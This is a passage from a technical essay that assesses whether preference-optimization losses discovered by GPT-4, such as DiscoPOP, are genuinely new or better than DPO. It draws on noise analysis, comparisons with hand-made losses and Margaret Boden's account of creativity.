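Patel and Patel also examined the components of the best objective. Replacing one of them, a blending weight that adapted to each search, with a constant improved all three of their measures. GPT-4's adaptive blends haven't been tested this way. DBAQL and AQFL with constant weights would be natural comparisons. CELL is already a fixed blend and differs from DiscoPOP only in its weights.

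In the second experiment, the same kind of loop could edit the whole ranking program, including its input features and how it combined models. All three runs beat the tuned standard method on the new searches. The best run's margin was 0.0057, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.0041 to 0.0073, and about 70% of the gains from the small data set carried over to the new searches. The wider space contained improvements large enough to distinguish from noise.

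Patel and Patel use this contrast to derive a test to run before starting a search. Researchers build one candidate by hand from the published literature, and go ahead with the search only if the candidate's gain is at least 2.5 times the noise. Lu and colleagues included three hand-made alternatives to DPO (SLiC, IPO and paired KTO) in GPT-4's first prompt, and none of them beat DPO. If the noise is taken as the standard deviation of 0.081, the threshold would be 0.20, more than twice DBAQL's lead. On this evidence, the search for preference losses would have failed the test.

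Patel and Patel's comparison covers only small decision-tree models trained on one data set of hotel searches, and loss functions may have more room for improvement in other settings. In Lu and colleagues' smaller trial on image classification, the search for losses used training runs of only 5 passes through the data. GPT-4's three best losses kept their advantage in runs of 100 passes and in other network designs.

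Patel and Patel also found that unequal tuning can change whether a discovered program beats the baseline. When they trained on the full data set, one of their discovered programs scored 0.4490 and beat a baseline tuned on the small data set, which scored 0.4349. After they retuned the baseline, it scored 0.4544 and beat the program. When they gave the program the baseline's settings, it scored 0.4619 and won again. No one has published an equivalent test of the seven preference losses on a conversation task, with β tuned separately for each loss.

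### Later comparisons

In the 2024 results, DPO was ahead of DiscoPOP on three of the four summarization measures that Lu and colleagues report. As of August 2026, the manual for Hugging Face's trainer still described those results inaccurately, stating that DiscoPOP outperformed other losses on summaries as well as on film reviews and AlpacaEval.

As of October 2026, independent comparisons that include DiscoPOP are hard to find. Researchers who propose new losses usually compare them with hand-made ones. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) compares its loss with DPO, SimPO and AlphaDPO, a variant with an adaptive margin. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) compares ten methods on MT-Bench, none of them DiscoPOP. Averaged over four models, their scores run from 8.78 to 9.18. DPO scores 9.05, and only two of the other nine methods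 score higher.

Hand-made losses have produced gains over DPO at least as large as DiscoPOP's. FocalPO, the hand-made loss closest in spirit to PADLL, beat DPO on AlpacaEval by 6.5 points with one model and 1.9 with another. *RePO* (2025), which uses a hinge-like loss, reports beating its best baseline by 0.2 to 2.8 points on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2. These gains come from other models and data, and from researchers testing their own methods, so they don't establish that either loss is better than DiscoPOP. Even so, a two-point gain over DPO is ordinary for a new preference loss.

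## When a discovered loss counts as new

Test scores don't show whether GPT-4 invented a new loss, because a loss's novelty doesn't depend on beating DPO. Lu and colleagues claim that a loss like DiscoPOP is new. Three arguments for this claim and one against it each rely on a premise that is false or too broad.

### "It is a function of the margin, so it is not new"

The argument against novelty has three premises:

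- DiscoPOP depends on a pair only through its margin.
- Tang and colleagues' Theorem 1 already covered every loss of that kind.
- A loss that existing theory covers is not new.

The claims about DiscoPOP and the theorem are true, but the claim about coverage is too broad. It would also mean that IPO and SLiC were not new, since they too are functions of the margin. Applying the claim only to losses that appeared after Tang and colleagues described the family would exempt IPO and SLiC, which both appeared in 2023. But then no margin loss written after early 2024 could be new, whatever its effect on the model. That would rule out hand-made losses such as FocalPO as well as GPT-4's.

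Any function of the margin is a margin loss, so being one doesn't determine which way a loss pushes, where it stops pushing, or whether it favors the majority's answer. Membership in the GPO family is more informative, because a convex loss that slopes downward at zero is calibrated, leaves evenly split pairs at a margin of zero, and has no local minimum on the minority's side. Belonging to a known family is therefore a good reason not to count CELL as new, since the theory had predicted its behavior, but a very weak reason in the case of DiscoPOP.

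### "No one had written it down"

Being unpublished is too weak a test of whether a formula is new, because changing a constant in a known loss also gives an unpublished formula. DPO with β = 0.0437, for example, would probably pass. The argument that these seven formulas are new relies on this test and on the premise that no one had published them. GPT-4 justified its "temperature-scaled" logistic loss as a way to curb overconfidence, but the formula is only DPO with β halved.

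The claim that no one had published the formulas is also hard to check. In *Computer Models of Creativity*, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden (2009) distinguishes ideas that are new to the person who has them (P-creative) from ideas that are new in history (H-creative). A claim that an idea is new in history is always provisional. Even whether a blend like CELL was new to GPT-4 is uncertain, because outsiders can't search the model's training data for it.

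### "It is not convex"

Being non-convex doesn't make a discovered loss new, because the Savage loss was already a non-convex preference loss. Even if non-convex losses were rare, finding one would not be much of an achievement, because a formula easily becomes non-convex. PADLL is non-convex because of a switch at zero, and AQL because its blending weight changes with the margin. A search that doesn't require convexity will produce non-convex losses even when they aren't the goal.

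DiscoPOP slopes upward at zero, unlike any of the six losses in Tang and colleagues' table, but no one has given a reason to want that slope. The Savage loss has a shape whose purpose its designers could state in advance, whereas GPT-4 got the upward slope by leaving β out of a sigmoid.

### "No person would have tried it"

A person designing a loss would normally make sure that training starts in the right direction. The argument is that DiscoPOP does not do this, so no person would have written it, and because it works, the search found something people would have missed.

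People do write losses whose weights depend on the margin, as *SLIME* shows, and a person could easily have made GPT-4's mistake. But a person who noticed the upward slope would probably not have kept it. GPT-4 doesn't seem to have detected it, since its code comments don't mention a dip. DiscoPOP works, but the models it trains are only about as good as DPO's, and its lead is within the noise.

A remaining question is whether an unexplained accident that works is a discovery. Boden gives the example of AARON, a drawing program by the painter Harold Cohen, which produces color schemes that Cohen admits he would not have had the courage to use. Cohen could see that the prints were good, but nobody can judge a preference loss by looking at it, so its value can only be judged by measurement.

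The other case comes from the University of Sussex, where a team used an evolutionary algorithm to design oscillator circuits in real hardware. One of the circuits was a primitive radio receiver that picked up a signal from a nearby computer monitor. The team later traced the effect to several causes, including printed circuit boards acting as aerials, the order in which switches had been set, and a plugged-in soldering iron. They had a radio before they could explain it, so an accident can be a discovery. But the effect was unmistakable, and someone could test the explanation by removing the causes and checking whether the circuit still worked.

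DiscoPOP's effect is not clear-cut, and nobody has published a test of the explanation for it. Lu and colleagues suggest that the dip in the loss curve catches mislabeled pairs, but their evidence comes from a model trained with the dip. Raising τ would remove the dip, and if a model trained that way did equally well, the dip would be a harmless accident.

If confirmed, the explanation would also add a design principle. Researchers could deliberately hold doubtful pairs at a fixed margin, using a trap whose width and depth suit the amount of noise. The researchers who inspected the curve came up with this idea only after the search had ended.

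### Four senses of new

Boden, in *Creativity in a Nutshell*, advises against asking whether an idea is creative, yes or no. It is better to ask how creative it is and in which ways. The four arguments run together at least four ways in which a loss can be new:

- as a formula, if no one had written the function before, ignoring changes of constants
- as a member of a new family, if it falls outside the set that existing theory describes
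- in its behavior, if it trains a model that the known losses can't match at any setting
- as an idea, if it rests on a reason that no one had used to design a preference loss.

A loss can be new in one way and old in the others. IPO uses squared error, one of the oldest formulas in statistics, but it introduced a target margin to preference training, so that training reduces a pair's margin when it exceeds the target. PADLL has a new formula, outside the GPO family, but it uses the old idea of giving less weight to labels that may be wrong.

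Boden distinguishes three kinds of creativity by how ideas arise. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when physicists compared the atom to the solar system. Exploratory creativity searches a "conceptual space", a style of thinking with its own rules. Transformational creativity changes one of those rules. For example, Kekulé proposed that benzene is a ring when chemists assumed organic molecules were open strings, and his proposal opened up a branch of chemistry.

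GPT-4's five blends are combinational. Lu and colleagues describe a similar process in the smaller search, for image classification losses, where GPT-4 proposed a label-smoothed loss, tuned it, tried a squared-error loss, and then combined the two for a further gain. Boden warns that a computer can produce new combinations endlessly, and that people value a combination only if they find some intelligible link between its parts. In 2009 she thought combination was the hardest of the three forms for a computer, because programs lacked the knowledge to tell good combinations from bad ones. GPT-4 has much of that knowledge, but the search selected losses by their MT-Bench scores.

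Temperature scaling and PADLL are exploratory. Boden concedes that the line between exploring and transforming is not sharp, because even a trivial rule change makes something possible that was impossible before. She counts superficial "tweaking" as exploration and leaves it to judgment which changes are superficial.

By that standard, none of the seven losses is clearly transformational. DiscoPOP breaks the rule that losses are convex, but the Savage loss had already broken it. AQFL breaks the rule that each pair's loss depends only on that pair, but so did the paired KTO loss in GPT-4's first prompt. Tang and colleagues came closer to a transformation when they replaced DPO's model of human choice with general binary classification, which made both the exponential and Savage losses available for preference training.

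New behavior matches none of Boden's three forms of creativity because it concerns an idea's value, which she treats separately as part of the definition of creativity. The case that the seven losses are new is weakest on behavior. Their formulas imply some unusual behavior, such as DiscoPOP's two optimal margins for evenly split pairs, but no one has shown that the trained models differ in a way that tuning a known loss could not reproduce.

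### How far the set-up fixed the answer

Boden imagines a twelve-year-old who has never read *Macbeth* and compares sleep to someone knitting up a raveled sleeve. The remark is imaginative, unless an adult has been encouraging her to use figures of speech and has mentioned some of the ingredients of this one. GPT-4's prompt provided both kinds of help, since it included the logistic and hinge losses as code and a request for references to the literature. Four of the seven losses use only the logistic and hinge losses, and the other three add only the exponential loss, which is standard in that literature.

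In the image classification trial, Lu and colleagues found that changing GPT-4's sampling temperature or how the prompt presented earlier results made little difference. They do not report a preference search that started without the known losses. Such a search would show how much those losses shaped the result.

The required function signature was a tighter constraint. It accepts only four log-probabilities per pair, so GPT-4 could not have written a loss that weights single tokens, uses scores from a reward model, or changes as training progresses. Boden makes a similar point about BACON, a family of programs that rediscovered Boyle's law, Ohm's law and Kepler's third law from experimental data. BACON found the laws itself, but its programmers had "spoon-fed" it the question by telling it to look for mathematical relationships, the simplest first. Boden says the great step in the history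 of physics had been to ask whether such relationships existed.

#### A family fixed in advance

*Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization*, a paper at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, takes the constraint further. The researchers first define a family, Mirror Preference Optimization, and then search only inside it. They start from the RLHF problem and replace the Kullback–Leibler penalty with a Bregman divergence, a more general kind of distance built from a convex function. Write p and q for the trained model's probabilities of the chosen and the rejected answer, and p₀ and q₀ for the reference model's. Training then maximizes

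g(β·[h(p) − h(p₀) − h(q) + h(q₀)]),

where g and h are increasing functions. If h is the logarithm, the expression in brackets is the margin, and if g is also log σ, the method is DPO. A variant without the reference model covers ORPO, a hand-made method that trains on imitation and preferences together.

Small neural networks represent the unknown functions. The networks have non-negative weights and are built from increasing functions, so the search can reach only increasing functions. The search uses evolution strategies, a method that makes random changes to the networks' parameters, trains 256 agents on the altered objectives, and moves the parameters toward the changes that worked best. The agents control simulated robots whose true reward is known, so their scores are easier to obtain and more reliable than MT-Bench grades.

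Every loss this search finds belongs to the family by construction. A dip like DiscoPOP's can't occur, because g never decreases. The researchers' contribution was the family itself, which is broader than the margin losses in one respect, because h need not be a logarithm.

According to *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization*, the discovered objectives differ from the hand-made ones mainly by continuing to train the agent long after the chosen behavior has become more probable than the rejected one. The researchers used this finding to design by hand a method for language models that shifts gradually from imitation to preference training, and they report that it beat the existing methods.

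#### Staying close to what works

Even when a language model can choose any formula, it may stay close to existing ones. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, ran 15 language models through the same evolutionary loop on eight tasks, including route planning, prompt writing, equation discovery and packing items into bins. They analyzed about 72,000 proposals and measured each one's novelty as its distance from the nearest earlier proposal.

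How often a model improved on its best result so far was the best predictor of how good its final solution was, explaining about twice as much of the variation as the model's unaided ability at the task. Successful models were "local refiners" that made frequent small improvements and concentrated their search around good solutions, while weak ones drifted. Novelty did not predict the quality of the final solution, and it helped only when the search was already concentrated. When the researchers let a weaker refiner write some of the proposals, results worsened sharply on route planning and bin packing, and less consistently on prompt writing.

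The loop causes part of this localization because it shows each model only parents from the top fifth of earlier solutions. Lu and colleagues instead showed GPT-4 its whole history. None of the eight tasks involves a preference loss, and most of the models date from 2024 or earlier.

Still, GPT-4's printed run fits the pattern. Its best-scoring proposals were small changes to DPO: PADLL, weighting by batch position, temperature scaling, and a logistic loss with a little hinge loss added. Proposals that departed further from DPO scored worse. But refining DPO against a score as noisy as MT-Bench produces many near-copies of DPO, and the one the search keeps may have scored highest by luck.

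### Fitting the nearest known loss

Near-copies can be detected before any training by fitting each known loss to the discovered one. The fit adjusts three constants in the known loss (its β, an overall scale, and an offset subtracted from the margin) to bring the two curves of pair weights as close together as possible. The offset raises the margin that a pair has to reach before the push on it fades. The discovered loss is a near-copy if little difference remains after fitting one of the known losses.

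The table applies this to GPT-4's losses at β = 0.05. The constants give a close fit, but it may not be the closest possible. The percentages are differences in pair weight.

| Loss | Nearest known loss | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | DPO, β = 0.025 | nothing |
| CELL | exponential, β = 0.043 | about 3% at most, for margins from −40 to 40 |
| DBAQL | DPO, β = 0.056 | almost nothing once the two margins in the batch are 4 apart; before that, the pushes through the variance |
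| AQL | SLiC, β = 0.05 | up to 18% for margins from −60 to 20, and a weak push above 20 |
| PADLL | DPO, β = 0.055, offset 16.4 | up to 26% for margins of 10 to 60 in either direction, and the jump at zero |
| DiscoPOP | DPO, β = 0.055, offset 6.4 | up to 26% for margins of 10 to 60 in either direction, and the wrong-way push near zero |
| PFL | DPO for pairs ranked correctly, SLiC for the others, both with β = 1 | an eightfold difference between the first pushes on the two groups |
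| AQFL | none | the same pair's weight changes by a third with its partner in the batch |

CELL is a new formula, but a developer could get nearly the same training from the exponential loss with a slightly smaller β. The formulas for PADLL and DiscoPOP look very different, but away from zero both losses resemble DPO with an offset.

IPO passes the test easily because its pair weight turns negative above its target, and no choice of constants makes DPO's weight negative. The human-designed FocalPO fails because, for scaled margins between −2 and 3, it comes within 8% of DPO with a β 12% higher and an offset of 0.58 in u. FocalPO's reported gains over DPO may still be real, but tuning an offset in DPO might have produced them.

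The fit should cover all the margins that pairs pass through during training. Every pair starts inside DiscoPOP's dip, but few of the film-review pairs ended up there. A fit that covered only the later margins would miss the dip, even though the dip sets the direction of the first step.

If a discovered loss's curve still differs from its closest fit in a known family, the trained models must also differ for the loss to count as new. Testing this takes several training runs with each loss, and the gap between the two groups of models has to exceed the spread within each group. For DiscoPOP, the closest fit is DPO with β near 0.055 and an offset near 6, and no one has published this comparison.
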